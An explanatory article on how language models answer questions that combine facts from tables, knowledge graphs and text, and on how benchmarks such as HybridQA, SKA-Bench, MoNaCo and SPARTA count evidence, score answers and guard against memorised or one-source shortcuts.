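# How language models combine facts from tables, knowledge graphs and text, and how this is tested

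## Questions whose answer is spread over tables, graphs and text

Question answering is the task of returning a correct, usually short, answer to a question in ordinary language. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can try to answer from what it learned in training or from material that the user supplies with the question. That material may be tables, such as company accounts, graphs, such as medical databases that link their entries, or prose, such as encyclopaedia articles. Some questions need one fact from a table and another from a paragraph. Researchers call this hybrid question answering, and they test models on it with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with reference answers.

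Chen, Zha and colleagues (2020) argued in *HybridQA* that free text covers more of the world, while structured data is better suited to questions that combine several conditions. This is the usual reason for mixing the two. For example, sorting footballers by goals is much faster with a table than with their biographies, but the table has no column for what each man did after he stopped playing. The researchers built about 70,000 questions on 13,000 Wikipedia tables, partly because such tables mostly hold information that the text lacks.

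### Rows, triples and passages

A knowledge unit is a common measure for counting evidence from tables, graphs and text. It is the smallest piece of evidence that a test counts: one table row, one triple or one passage. A row needs its column headings to make its numbers meaningful. A triple is one fact in a knowledge graph, which is a network of things and the relations between them. Each triple has a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Central America, contains, Guatemala). A passage is usually a paragraph.

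*SKA-Bench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) divides its sources in this way. It has 921 questions over tables, graphs and mixtures of each with text. Human experts marked the units that each answer needs, called required units. Everything else in the context, the material given to the model, is a distractor. In the questions that mix graphs with text, a required triple averaged 22 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and a required passage averaged 1,054, so two required units can be two short lines or several pages.

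### The Middlesbrough question

One of Liu and colleagues' questions asks for an athlete's goals, and identifies him only as the man who went into management in 1994 as player-manager of Middlesbrough, an English football club. The context contains a table of players, of which three rows and four columns are enough to show the problem:

| Player | Position | Years | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jesse Pennington | Left back | 1903–22 | 0 |
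| Bryan Robson | Central midfielder | 1974–81 | 46 |
| Billy Bassett | Outside right | 1886–99 | 77 |

It also contains passages, including a short biography of Bryan Robson that mentions his start at Middlesbrough. The biography links the description to Robson's name, which identifies his row in the table, and the Goals column of that row gives the answer, 46. The biography and Robson's row are the required units. The other rows are distractors, as is a passage about West Bromwich Albion, the club whose players the table lists.

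Without Robson's row, the model can still identify him, but its input doesn't give his goals. Facts learned in training may then mislead it. Robson scored 46 goals for West Bromwich Albion, 100 for Manchester United and 26 for England, so the model could identify the right man but give his total for the wrong team.

Without the biography, the table lists goal totals but doesn't show who became a manager. A model can guess, or it may have learned in training that Robson managed Middlesbrough. In that case it can find his row and answer 46 without using the biography, and the tester wrongly records that it combined the table and the text.

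A model relying only on the evidence should decline to answer either broken version. Liu and colleagues went further by removing every required unit, leaving only distractors, and asking the model whether it could answer. Among eight models from 2024 and early 2025, average refusal rates ranged from 50.4% for the small Llama 3.1 8B to 83.4% for TableGPT-2, a model tuned for tables. DeepSeek-R1, the best of the eight at answering questions, refused 78.7% of the time. A weakness of this measure is that a model that refused everything would score 100%. Leaving one of two required units in place would probably make the test harder, because the remaining unit looks relevant.

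Results from older, now outdated systems still suggest that questions of this kind depend on both tables and text. Liu and colleagues took their table-and-text questions from a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, who had tested systems with access to one or both sources. A system that saw only the tables got 8.3% of answers exactly right, one that saw only the passages got 19.1%, and one that used both got 43.8%. People got 88.2%.

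The 19.1% suggests that some questions can be answered from one source alone, a risk Chen and colleagues knew about. They describe a "fake" hybrid question about the birth date of the runner who carried Burma's flag at the 2012 Olympics. It seems to need the table of flag bearers, but only one bearer in the table was a runner, so his biography is enough. Their experts had to find and remove such questions.

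### Required units and hops

A hop is one step of reasoning whose result the next step needs. The Middlesbrough question is a chain question with two required units and two hops, because a reader needs the name from the biography to pick the row in the table. *Play by the Type Rules* (2025) gives another example, which asks for the points total of the player who won rugby league's 2012 NRL Grand Final with Melbourne. An article identifies the player, and a table lists his points. About a fifth of Chen and colleagues' questions go from a passage to a table in this way. The most common pattern, at 35.1%, goes from a passage to a table and then to another passage.

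The number of units a question requires often differs from its number of hops. In another question from Liu and colleagues, someone with nail dystrophy (malformed nails) and chemosis (swelling of the membrane over the eye) asks which skin disease might be the cause. One triple links chemosis to toxic epidermal necrolysis, and another links nail dystrophy to the same disease. This is a parallel question because a reader can look up the diseases for each symptom in any order and keep what appears on both lists. The experts also marked a passage that defines the disease as a severe skin condition, so the question requires three units. That is one more than the Middlesbrough question, although the symptoms form no chain.

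Their question about which Central American nation has the Alta Verapaz Department also has three required units, all of them triples. Guatemala has Alta Verapaz as an administrative division, Central America contains Guatemala, and Guatemala is a country. Each triple corresponds to a separate condition that the same candidate must meet. One distractor places Gran Colombia, a nineteenth-century state, in Central America, so it meets one condition but not another.

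Only one country has a department called Alta Verapaz, so the triple about administrative divisions is enough to answer the question, and the other two only confirm the answer. The count of required units is therefore closer to the number needed for a full justification than to the number a model must find to answer correctly.

Published papers use these terms loosely. *LiveSearchBench* (2025), for example, calls a question about which footballer has played for Real Madrid, Juventus and Al Nassr "multi-hop", even though it consists of three parallel triples that share one entity, Cristiano Ronaldo.

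Questions with several answers widen the gap. Guatemala borders Mexico, Belize, Honduras and El Salvador. Finding all four in a graph takes four triples, each a single hop from Guatemala. Liu and colleagues told their experts to mark the units for every answer, and their graph questions average 1.96 answers and 4.25 required units.

In *MoNaCo*, Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) ask which Nobel Prize category has the fewest Asian-born recipients. Answering this takes 871 Wikipedia pages by their count, but only six steps, presumably because most of the pages are used for one step, looking up where a laureate was born, which is repeated hundreds of times. In *FanOutQA*, Zhu, Hwang and colleagues (2024) use the term "fan-out" for this pattern of finding a list of things and then consulting a document about each.

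Wolfson and colleagues also compared their benchmark with older ones, including the text benchmarks HotpotQA and MuSiQue and QAMPARI, whose questions have long lists of answers. These are averages per question:

| Benchmark | Wikipedia pages | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| MuSiQue | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| FanOutQA, by Zhu and colleagues | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| QAMPARI | 13.0 | 1.6 |
| MoNaCo, by Wolfson and colleagues | 43.3 | 5.0 |

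The steps are approximate. They include operations such as counting and sorting, and GPT-4o wrote the plans they are taken from for every benchmark except MoNaCo. Zhu and colleagues report an average of seven hops per question, not the 3.2 in the table. Their 1,034 questions break down into 7,305 sub-questions, about seven each, so they evidently counted every lookup as a hop. Accuracy tends to fall as the number of required units increases, and a tester who sees only "seven hops" cannot tell whether the model faced a long chain or a long list.

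### What the model has in front of it

In an oracle setting, the tester gives the system the evidence it needs, so the system does not have to search. The purest version includes only that evidence, while Liu and colleagues mix in distractors. In a retrieval setting, the system must first find the evidence in a larger collection, such as the whole of Wikipedia. A closed-book test supplies only the question, so it measures model memory, which is what the model knows from training.

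Most of the models Zhu and colleagues tested, of the GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation, did worse with search than with no evidence, though the team had expected scores to rise from closed-book to retrieval to oracle. Long retrieved passages filled the context, and the models summarised the latest passage instead of answering the question. Wolfson and colleagues saw something similar in 2025 with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Giving these models the full evidence raised their F1 (a score explained below) by about 10 points over memory alone, to 58.7% at best, while giving them twenty documents from a simple keyword search lowered it by more than 12 points. Those models are old, and better search would change the figures, but a retrieval score always depends on both how good the search is and how well the model reads what it finds.

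Models can answer some questions from memory, which complicates testing in every setting, and the problem grows as models improve. *Hi-Q* (2026) reports that, without any evidence supplied, GPT-4o-mini answered 13.1% of MuSiQue questions exactly right and GPT-5 answered 25.0%. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026), however, reports near-zero accuracy in the same kind of experiment on MuSiQue, and takes this as confirmation that the models it tested rely on the documents.

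I would not rely on that zero, because most of those models replied "Unanswerable", which does not show that they lack the fact.

A model can also draw on its memory when it already has some of the documents. *Hi-Q* reports that GPT-5, when rewriting its search queries, often filled in linking names that the search had never returned. In the Middlesbrough question, this would mean filling in the linking name without having the biography.

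*RECON* (2026) has three models try every question without evidence before the test, and removes any question that at least two of them answer correctly. A newer model may know more than these three, so it may still answer some of the remaining questions without evidence.

### Exact match and F1

Exact match (EM) is the percentage of answers that are identical to a reference answer after some light cleaning. F1 gives partial credit. It combines precision P, the share of the model's answer that is correct, with recall R, the share of the reference answer that the model found:

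F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low whenever either is low. *SQuAD* (2016), an early reading benchmark, applied it to words. Suppose the reference is "monsoon trough" and the answer is "movement of the monsoon trough". The exact match (EM) score is 0. SQuAD's rules drop "the", so two of the four remaining words match, giving a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. *LitSeg* (2026) defines a cleaning step that removes capitals and punctuation but keeps articles, which would give the same answer an F1 of 0.57.

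For questions with several answers, it makes more sense to count whole answers than words. *PhantomWiki* (2025) does this, and Liu and colleagues likewise compare the model's list with the reference list. Suppose a model names Mexico, Belize and Honduras as Guatemala's neighbours but omits El Salvador. All three answers are correct, so precision is 3/3 = 1, but the full list has four, so recall is 3/4 = 0.75. F1 is then 2 × 1 × 0.75 / 1.75, or about 0.86, while a rule that requires the complete list gives zero. If the model also adds Nicaragua, precision and F1 both fall to 0.75.

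The choice of measure can change how good a result looks. OpenAI's o3, the best model in Wolfson and colleagues' closed-book test, had an average F1 of 61.2% but answered only 38.7% of the questions perfectly. Its average precision was 68.1% and its average recall 59.5%. Calculating F1 from those two averages would give 63.5%; the reported figure differs because it is the average of the F1 scores for individual questions.

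String matching can also misjudge answers. "Forty-six" scores zero under both EM and F1 if the reference is "46". Zhu and colleagues used a looser measure, the share of reference answers that occur anywhere in the response, but a model could get full marks on the Middlesbrough question by copying out the entire Goals column. They therefore also had GPT-4 judge whether each response matched the reference in meaning, as Wolfson and colleagues later did with GPT-4.1. A judge model handles "forty-six" correctly but makes other mistakes.

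A tester must therefore decide which questions to ask, which context to supply and which score to report. A recent model may already know Robson's career, so the tester must decide whether to use the Middlesbrough question at all. If they do, they can supply just the biography and the table row, hide them among hundreds of distractors, or make the system search for them. They must also decide whether "46 goals" counts as a match for "46".

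## Selecting questions and marking the facts each one needs

Older benchmarks are a convenient source of questions because every question already has a reference answer, but they rarely list the facts behind that answer. A tester needs to know these facts to count them, remove one, or mix them with distractors. Building a test from old questions therefore means discarding the bad questions and marking the evidence for the good ones.

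### From old questions to marked ones

Liu and colleagues drew random samples from six older datasets. WebQSP and CWQ contain questions about Freebase, a general knowledge graph that shut down in 2016. CWQ is built on WebQSP and is harder. Each question in WTQ and TableBench is about a single table. STaRK combines graphs with text, and the sampled questions cover medicine and Amazon products. HybridQA is the table-and-text benchmark described earlier.

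| Evidence | Source of the questions | Sampled | Kept | Average required units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | WebQSP, CWQ | 900 | 233 | 4.25 triples |
| Table | WTQ, TableBench | 700 | 295 | 3.40 rows |
| Graph and text | STaRK | 300 | 195 | 2.53 triples and 1.92 passages |
| Table and text | HybridQA, by Chen and colleagues | 200 | 198 | 1.17 rows and 1.28 passages |

Three experts with computer science backgrounds marked the units needed to derive each answer. The median question took them between 3.6 minutes (tables) and 6.8 minutes (graphs with text). They followed five rules:

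1. Delete the question if its reference answer is wrong.
2. If the question has several answers, mark the units for all of them.
3. If the question needs a calculation over the whole table, change it or delete it.
4. Delete the question if its table stops making sense when the rows change order.
5. If a question about mixed sources uses only one kind, change it or delete it.

The rules about whole-table calculations and row order suit the next step, in which the team lengthened the tables with synthetic distractors and shuffled the rows. An extra row would change a total or an average and make the reference answer wrong. Because of these rules, the benchmark can't measure how well models handle a question such as "what was the average attendance?", where every row is a required unit.

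Graph-and-text questions need 4.45 units on average and table-and-text questions need only 2.45 (last column of the table), so a difference in accuracy between the two groups may come from the number of units needed rather than the type of source.

### Wrong answers in the source datasets

The experts kept only about a quarter of the graph questions. Wrong reference answers probably explain many of the deletions. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 graph benchmarks by hand. They judged 52% of the sampled WebQSP answers and 49.3% of the sampled CWQ answers correct.

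Some of the reference answers were always wrong, such as "2005" for the WebQSP question "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" Others are out of date. For example, the answer given for the current president of Peru is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. Still others are incomplete, so a model loses marks for a correct answer that the annotators left out. A tester who reuses these questions without checking the answers will sometimes penalise the better model.

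By contrast, the experts may have deleted too few of the table-and-text questions, since they removed only two of the 200. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *SPARTA*, re-inspected 100 random HybridQA questions and found five whose answer was wrong or impossible to derive, and five more with an incomplete list of answers. At a rate of five in 100, the experts should have deleted about ten of the 200 under the rule on wrong answers. Both samples are small, and the experts may have repaired some questions instead of deleting them, but a few bad answers probably remain.

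Checking every question by hand is slow. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took a sample of 80 questions from MuSiQue, the text benchmark, and inspected only those that at most two of nine models had answered correctly. Seven were defective. One was "Who is the child of Mahmoud Mirza's father?", with Ahmad Shah Qajar as the expected answer. All nine models answered Mahmoud Mirza, who is also a child of that father. This method is good at finding questions that are unfairly hard, but it misses a wrong expected answer when the models give the same one.

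### Sufficient and necessary evidence

After each round of marking, Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-v3, a general-purpose language model, each question with its reference answer and marked units, and asked whether the units led to all, some or none of the answers. The experts then re-marked the questions that failed. This cycle continued until more than 95% of the 921 questions passed, which could leave up to 46 that still failed.

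This procedure tests whether the marked units are sufficient for the answer to follow, but not whether each one is necessary. A unit is necessary if the answer no longer follows when that unit is removed from the context. Necessity therefore depends on everything else in the context, including the supposed distractors. For example, if a second passage mentions that Robson managed Middlesbrough, his biography is no longer necessary.

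A set of facts that is sufficient to answer a question remains sufficient when unnecessary facts are added. The experts marked three triples for the Guatemala question, and together they are sufficient, but the one about Alta Verapaz gives the answer by itself. A tester who sorts questions by the number of facts required would therefore record this question as needing three, even though a model can answer it with one.

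The check should be better at catching missing units, but it has a weakness there too, because DeepSeek-v3 is given the answer. With the number 46 and Robson's row, a model that has learned about his time at Middlesbrough in training might well accept the evidence without the biography. A stricter test would hide the answer and have the model work it out from the marked units, though the model could still supply missing facts from its training.

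### Whether a question needs both sources

Chen and colleagues tried to make both sources necessary when the questions were written. Each crowd worker saw a table and the passages its cells linked to, and wrote six questions that drew on both. Five graduate students then accepted or rejected the work. Because workers tended to ask about the top of the table and the first few sentences of a passage, the team highlighted regions spread evenly over the table and rejected sets of questions whose answers all came from the opening sentences. They also dropped a question if a simple word-matching search could find the answer passage without the table. Filtering reduced the set from about 78,000 questions to 69,611.

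The team then compared three systems. The table-only system turned the question into a simple database query. The passage-only system retrieved five passages and read at most 512 tokens of them. The combined system looked for relevant cells, moved along the row and, where necessary, read the passage linked to the cell it reached. All three relied on BERT, an early language model, so their scores are now of historical interest. These are the percentages of exact matches on the test set, split by where the answer was:

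| System | Answer in table | Answer in passage | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table only | 14.2 | 2.6 | 8.3 |
| Passages only | 8.9 | 25.5 | 19.1 |
| Both | 56.2 | 37.5 | 43.8 |

The comparison doesn't show which questions need both sources, and a system given only one source may read it badly and fail even when the evidence is there. The 19.1% is therefore closer to a minimum. A current model given only the passages would probably answer more of the questions, partly by reading better and partly from memory.

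Park and colleagues examined 100 HybridQA questions and found errors in 21. In 11 of those 21, the table and the passage stated the same fact, so one source was enough. If the same 11% share holds for the 200 questions that Liu and colleagues sampled, about 22 needed rewriting under the rule on mixed sources.

The problem was worse in TAT-QA, a benchmark built from financial reports, where 29 of 100 questions needed only one source. In MultiHiertt, another financial benchmark, only four did, but 14 had answers that were wrong or could not be derived. For FinQA, a third financial benchmark, Park and colleagues report an overall error rate of 27% in one place and 17% in another, and only the lower figure fits their breakdown of the errors. They were also arguing for their own benchmark, in which they found no errors, so an outside audit would be more convincing.

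### Deleting one fact at a time

Even when a question draws on both a table and a passage, a model can sometimes answer it without doing every reasoning step. Researchers have studied such shortcuts mainly in text benchmarks. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020) defines "disconnected reasoning" as answering without using one part of the evidence to select and use the other.

To check whether a model can answer a question without connecting the facts, a tester splits the required facts into two groups and runs the model twice, leaving out a different group each time. The tester then combines the two outputs in a trivial way, such as keeping the answer with the higher score. If the result is right, the model did not need to connect the facts. For the Middlesbrough question, one run would leave out Robson's biography and the other would leave out his row in the table. If either run confidently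 produces 46, the question is poor evidence that a model can link Robson to his row.

Tao and colleagues took a similar approach with models from 2026. They first gave a model the full context and kept the questions it answered correctly. They then deleted one marked piece of evidence at a time and asked again. Their "behavioral necessity rate" is calculated in two steps:

1. For each question, divide the number of deletions that made the answer wrong by the number of deletions tried.
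2. Average the results over all the questions that the model had answered correctly with the full context.

Suppose a model answers two questions correctly. The first has two marked facts, and removing either one makes the answer wrong, so its score is 2/2 = 1. The second has four marked facts, but only one is needed for a correct answer, so its score is 1/4 = 0.25. The necessity rate is the average of the two scores, (1 + 0.25) / 2, or 62.5%. Averaging within each question first prevents questions with many facts from dominating the result.

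A model might also answer wrongly just because the text has a gap, so as a control the team deleted a similar amount of irrelevant text. The figures below are percentages, averaged over DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. 2WikiMultiHopQA is another text benchmark with marked evidence.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, full context | Accuracy, irrelevant text deleted | Accuracy, one fact deleted | Necessity rate |
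|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 | 27.4 |
| HotpotQA | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 | 16.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 | 17.0 |

The control had almost no effect, so the drop after deleting one fact comes from the missing fact. Yet most deletions caused no drop, which is surprising for MuSiQue because it excludes questions that seemed open to disconnected reasoning.

The rate was even lower, between 6.6% and 8.1%, on 81 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark whose questions combine information from several Wikipedia articles. However, a language model had proposed the steps for these questions and the evidence for each step, so some of the marked facts may not have been necessary.

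After a fact is deleted, a model may still give the same answer because it remembers it, because another passage supplies the missing fact, or because the wording gives the answer away. The necessity rate doesn't distinguish between these reasons. As Tao and colleagues acknowledge, it also doesn't show what the model did when the fact was present. A model may use the biography when it has one and rely on memory when it doesn't. The MuSiQue figure therefore doesn't show that models fake their reasoning 73% of the time.

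A model can also use memory to skip an intermediate step in its reasoning. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research into how models carry out multi-step reasoning, describes "factual shortcuts", in which a model associates the question directly with the answer. According to the survey, performance falls by a factor of nearly three when researchers remove these shortcuts.

But memory is only part of the explanation. Tao and colleagues rebuilt 73 MuSiQue questions in stages. Rewriting the evidence with invented names and splitting some facts into two raised the necessity rate, the share of deletions that made a difference, from 23.3% to 57.9%. The rate reached 91.3% only when the team added complete paths to wrong answers.

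In one example, a question asks where the manuscript by Evan's son is displayed. If the context mentions only one museum, a model can name it without knowing who wrote the manuscript. If the context also mentions a manuscript by Evan's nephew in a different museum, the model needs the family relationship to tell which museum is correct. The changes lowered accuracy on the full context from 94.9% to 82.8%, so the questions became somewhat harder but remained answerable.

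The same test would suit the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, who removed all the required units together but marked them in a way that also allows removing them one at a time. Based on their averages, this would take about 3,350 extra runs per model. Questions with several answers would need a different score. If the tester deletes the triple that links Guatemala to Belize, the model should omit Belize but still list the other three neighbours, so the tester should check which answers disappear as well as whether the whole list is still right.

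### Answers from memory

Even with an accurate reference answer, a question is a poor test of graph use if the model can answer it without the graph. FreeBaseQA had the highest accuracy in the audit by Zhang and colleagues, with 98.7% of its sampled answers correct. But GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got 90.4% of the dataset's questions exactly right without seeing the graph. Most of these were simple quiz questions that each needed only one fact.

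A tester can remove questions that models answer without evidence, as *RECON* does, or base new ones on documents published after the models' training. Removing questions requires a closed-book run, in which the models are given no evidence, and the results of that run depend heavily on how the tester words the instructions.

*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 125 questions about Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. When given no facts, the models reached an F1 of 0.299 if told to answer to the best of their knowledge, but only 0.035 if told to use only the provided facts. With a reworded version of that restriction, they scored 0.019.

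The models had the same stored knowledge in each case. Their scores were lower mostly because they followed the instruction, so the drop shows very little about what they had memorized. The near-zero MuSiQue result in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, where most models replied "Unanswerable", may have a similar cause.

### A false finding from mismatched prompts

This effect led Canedo to a false conclusion. The first version of the experiment compared models that had a graph with models that had none. Only the models with a graph were restricted to the provided facts, which seems reasonable, since the others were given none.

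On questions labelled as four-hop, the models scored 0.208 with the graph and 0.545 without it. The loss was smaller on three-hop questions. The models were allowed to answer from memory only when they had no graph, so the graph was not the only difference between the two groups. On questions that models can often answer from memory, this permission helped more than the graph did. Canedo instead took the lower scores as a sign that a graph written out as text interferes with longer reasoning.

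Canedo retracted the finding after running the comparison again with the same restriction on both sides:

| Hops | Questions | F1 without graph | F1 with graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 0.014 | 0.823 |
| 2 | 36 | 0.046 | 0.567 |
| 3 | 29 | 0.044 | 0.311 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.061 | 0.208 |

The graph now helps at one, two and three hops. The gain at four hops is too uncertain to count because it is measured on 12 questions and shrinks from 0.147 to 0.028 when the two questions that gained most are removed.

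The number of hops may not be what causes the fall in accuracy in the last column. All the one-hop and two-hop questions came from LC-QuAD 2.0, and all the longer ones came from QALD-10. These datasets also differ in other ways, such as the number of answers per question.

The evidence was also often insufficient. Canedo built each graph extract from the database query that defines the correct answer, which should have made this an oracle setting. Excluding questions that ask for a count, the extracts contained all the answers for every one-hop question but for only four of 11 four-hop questions. The extract for a question about where the poet Alexander Pope is buried contained facts about Alexander von Humboldt and Alex Salmond, because the software had matched the name to the wrong person. A sufficiency check like the one with DeepSeek-v3 could have caught this before the experiment.

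Even after the retraction, it's possible that a graph might still lower scores. In another comparison, Canedo let the models use their memory as well as the graph, and they still scored lower on the four-hop questions (0.425) than models without a graph (0.545). But the prompts again differed in wording, and most of these questions lacked the evidence needed to answer them, so it's unclear whether the graph lowered the score.

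The right instruction for a no-evidence baseline therefore depends on what the baseline is for. To find questions whose answers a model has memorised, the tester should let it use everything it knows. To measure what the evidence adds, the tester should give the same instructions with and without the evidence. If those instructions forbid the model to use its memory, the baseline falls towards zero, and the measured gain can be much larger than the benefit to someone who would otherwise let the model answer freely.

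Prompts being compared must also require the same answer format. Canedo also tried to measure how much the restriction lowers F1 when the graph is present. The restricted prompt required a line beginning with "Answer:", while the other allowed free prose, which the scoring program sometimes failed to read. With a backup method for reading prose, the restriction appeared to lower F1 by 0.045, but without that method it appeared to raise F1 by 0.039 on the same responses. Both results were statistically significant, and Canedo concluded that the experiment could not measure the restriction's effect.

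## Generating questions with a set number of steps

A tester who generates new questions can choose the number of steps, then make as many questions as the experiment needs. Reusing old questions means accepting whatever mix of step counts their writers produced, which left Canedo with only 12 four-hop questions.

One way to generate questions with a set number of steps is to write a database query, run it to get the answer, and have a language model turn the query into an ordinary question. *MTabVQA* (2025) does this for tables shown as images. Park and colleagues do it for tables combined with text in their benchmark, SPARTA. The files they released contain 1,130 questions in each of three domains (basketball, films and medicine).

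### Storing prose as rows

A database query can't reliably pick facts out of prose, so Park and colleagues also store the facts from the passages as rows in extra tables. They keep these fact tables in the same database as the original tables, which lets one query draw on both. The tested system gets the original tables and the passages but not the fact tables, so it has to find the same facts in the prose.

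For basketball, the passages are game reports from ROTOWIRE, an existing dataset that includes tables of each game's statistics. The team linked these tables to six public tables on subjects such as salaries, awards and the draft, matching rows by player and team name. For films and medicine, the team started with tables instead, set some aside as fact tables, and turned those into text with handwritten templates. Both methods avoid most of the mistakes a language model would make when extracting facts from ordinary prose.

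### A two-step query, run by hand

The Middlesbrough question shows how this works. The original table, `players`, lists West Bromwich Albion footballers:

| player | first_year | goals |
|---|---|---|
| Jesse Pennington | 1903 | 0 |
| Bryan Robson | 1974 | 46 |
| Billy Bassett | 1886 | 77 |

The fact table, `manager_starts`, holds facts from biographies:

| person | club | year |
|---|---|---|
| Bryan Robson | Middlesbrough | 1994 |
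| Steve McClaren | Middlesbrough | 2001 |
| Bryan Robson | West Bromwich Albion | 2004 |

In SQL, the standard language for database queries, SELECT names the column to return, FROM names the table, and WHERE sets the conditions. One query can sit inside another:

```
SELECT goals FROM players
WHERE player IN (
    SELECT person FROM manager_starts
    WHERE club = 'Middlesbrough' AND year = 1994)
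```

The inner query runs first. Two rows of the fact table mention Middlesbrough, but only one has the year 1994, so the result is Bryan Robson. The outer query then looks him up in `players` and returns 46. Written as a question, the full query is "How many goals did the player who became manager of Middlesbrough in 1994 score for West Bromwich Albion?"

Park and colleagues count one hop for each link between an outer query and an inner one, so by their count this question has one hop, not two. Their deepest chains have three links and therefore four lookups. This difference matters when comparing SPARTA with other benchmarks.

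Inner queries can also sit side by side, as when a player must appear on both a list of award winners and a list of high earners. Park and colleagues generated equal numbers of questions in six shapes to compare deeper questions with broader ones. These questions make up just over half of the benchmark, and the other 45.5% have no inner query.

### Repairing queries that return nothing

When a language model writes a long query all at once, the query often matches nothing, such as one for a left back with 200 goals. Park and colleagues therefore had Llama 3.1 70B build each query from the inside out. The model writes the innermost query one clause at a time and runs it after each clause. Once that query works, the model wraps another query around it and runs the combined query.

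Suppose the model adds the condition `first_year > 1980` to the outer query above. Robson's first year was 1974, so the query now returns nothing. The repair has three steps:

1. The software removes conditions, starting with the latest, until the query returns something. Here it gets Robson's row back.
2. It takes that row as a sample and traces which condition in the full query excludes it.
3. The model rewrites only that condition, perhaps as `first_year > 1970`, and the query returns 46 again.

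The team compared this method with two simpler ones, using each to produce 600 working nested queries for the basketball domain:

| Method | Model calls | Calls per query | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add all inner queries at once, without checks | 13,962 | 23.3 | 32.0 |
| Build from the inside out, without repair | 8,253 | 13.8 | 10.8 |
| Build from the inside out, with repair | 4,722 | 7.9 | 7.3 |

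Even with repair, about a third of the calls were retries, since 3,074 would have been enough if every step had worked the first time. Repair saved the most on queries with several inner queries side by side. With three inner queries, the one-shot method used 17 times the ideal number of calls, compared with 1.6 times with repair. This is probably because each inner query returns a list of players, but no player is on all three lists.

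Running each partial query as the model writes also reduces repetition. While generating 500 usable simple, unnested queries, the model produced 1,265 duplicates when it wrote each query in a single step, but only 27 when it ran the partial queries.

A second language-model system then turns each query into a question, and three computer science graduate students check and correct the wording. They spent 1,493 minutes on 3,300 questions, or about 27 seconds each. Park and colleagues estimate that writing the same number of HybridQA questions takes 6,600 minutes, or two minutes each. This matches the rate reported by Chen and colleagues, whose crowd workers took an average of 12 minutes to write six questions.

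The comparison leaves out the work of designing SPARTA's databases and templates, and the work of the graduate students who reviewed the crowd workers' questions for HybridQA.

### Steps that make no difference

The repaired condition in the example, `first_year > 1970`, doesn't change the answer. The inner query has already narrowed the table down to Robson, so a model can ignore the condition and still answer 46. SPARTA's method catches conditions that leave no results, but Park and colleagues don't describe a check for conditions that exclude nothing.

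One of their published questions has this problem. It asks for centres who are taller than the average point guard drafted after 1990 and have taken more than eight rebounds in a game. Centres are usually the tallest players on a basketball team and point guards the shortest, so a model could skip the inner query, which calculates the average height, and get the same list or nearly the same.

A database makes this easy to test. The tester can remove each condition in turn, run the query again, and discard the question if the answer stays the same. This would be an automatic counterpart to the deletion tests by Tao and colleagues and would need no language model. *PEARL* (2026), which generates questions over several linked tables, has a related requirement that removing any one table must make the question unanswerable.

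In SPARTA, a question can require far more units than it has hops. Another question asks how many films have a median rating above 5 and an average rating above 5.5. It has no inner query, so it counts as zero hops, but a system has to find all 4,877 matching rows to answer it. A tester interested in the number of facts should record how many rows each query uses as well as how deeply it nests.

### Questions whose answers a model already knows

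SPARTA also includes questions that a model can answer from memory, such as who won the NBA's Most Valuable Player award in the 1986 season. A language model is likely to give the correct answer, Larry Bird, without looking it up.

This is related to contamination, the leak of test material into training data. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In test-data contamination, a model has trained on the test questions or close copies. In task contamination, it has trained on the benchmark's practice examples, so it has learned the format even if it hasn't seen the test. According to *FictionalQA* (2025), fairly small leaks can raise scores, even when the leaked questions are reworded. Filtering the training data only partly solves the problem, because paraphrases and translations easily get past the standard filters (*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval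 Systems*, 2026).

*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) argues that newly generated questions should be less prone to contamination, even if a model has trained on the source material. New questions do keep a model from relying on memorised questions, but it can still answer from memory if it has learned the underlying fact, as with Larry Bird.

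The effect of known facts can be large. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, gave three Qwen models the sports questions from CRAG, a benchmark developed in March 2024, without any documents. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Training data up to | All sports questions | Fast-changing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
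| Qwen2 72B | June 2023 | 16.2 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | October 2023 | 23.8 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | mid-2024 | 32.7 | 27.4 |

Lin and colleagues attribute most of the rise to newer training data, because the models' general ability improved by only 6.7%. That figure is weak evidence because it is a percentage change in a chatbot rating with no meaningful zero, so it can't be compared with a change in accuracy. The last column is more convincing, since better reasoning alone would not give a model knowledge of recent results, and the newest model is less than half the size of the other two.

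### Paths through newly published papers

To avoid known facts, Lin and colleagues built HybridRAG-Bench from papers that appeared after the models' stated training cut-offs. Their method has four stages:

1. Collect papers on a chosen topic and from a chosen period from arXiv, a website where researchers post their work.
2. Use a language model to extract a knowledge graph from the papers, merge different names for the same thing, and link each triple to the text that supports it.
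3. Pick a path through the graph and give it to a model, together with the supporting text. The model writes a question whose answer is the last entity on the path.
4. Use a model to discard questions that the evidence doesn't answer, and those with phrases such as "in this paper".

A path might lead from a training method to the dataset its inventors used, then to the university that collected the dataset. The question would ask which university collected the data that the method's inventors used, without naming the dataset.

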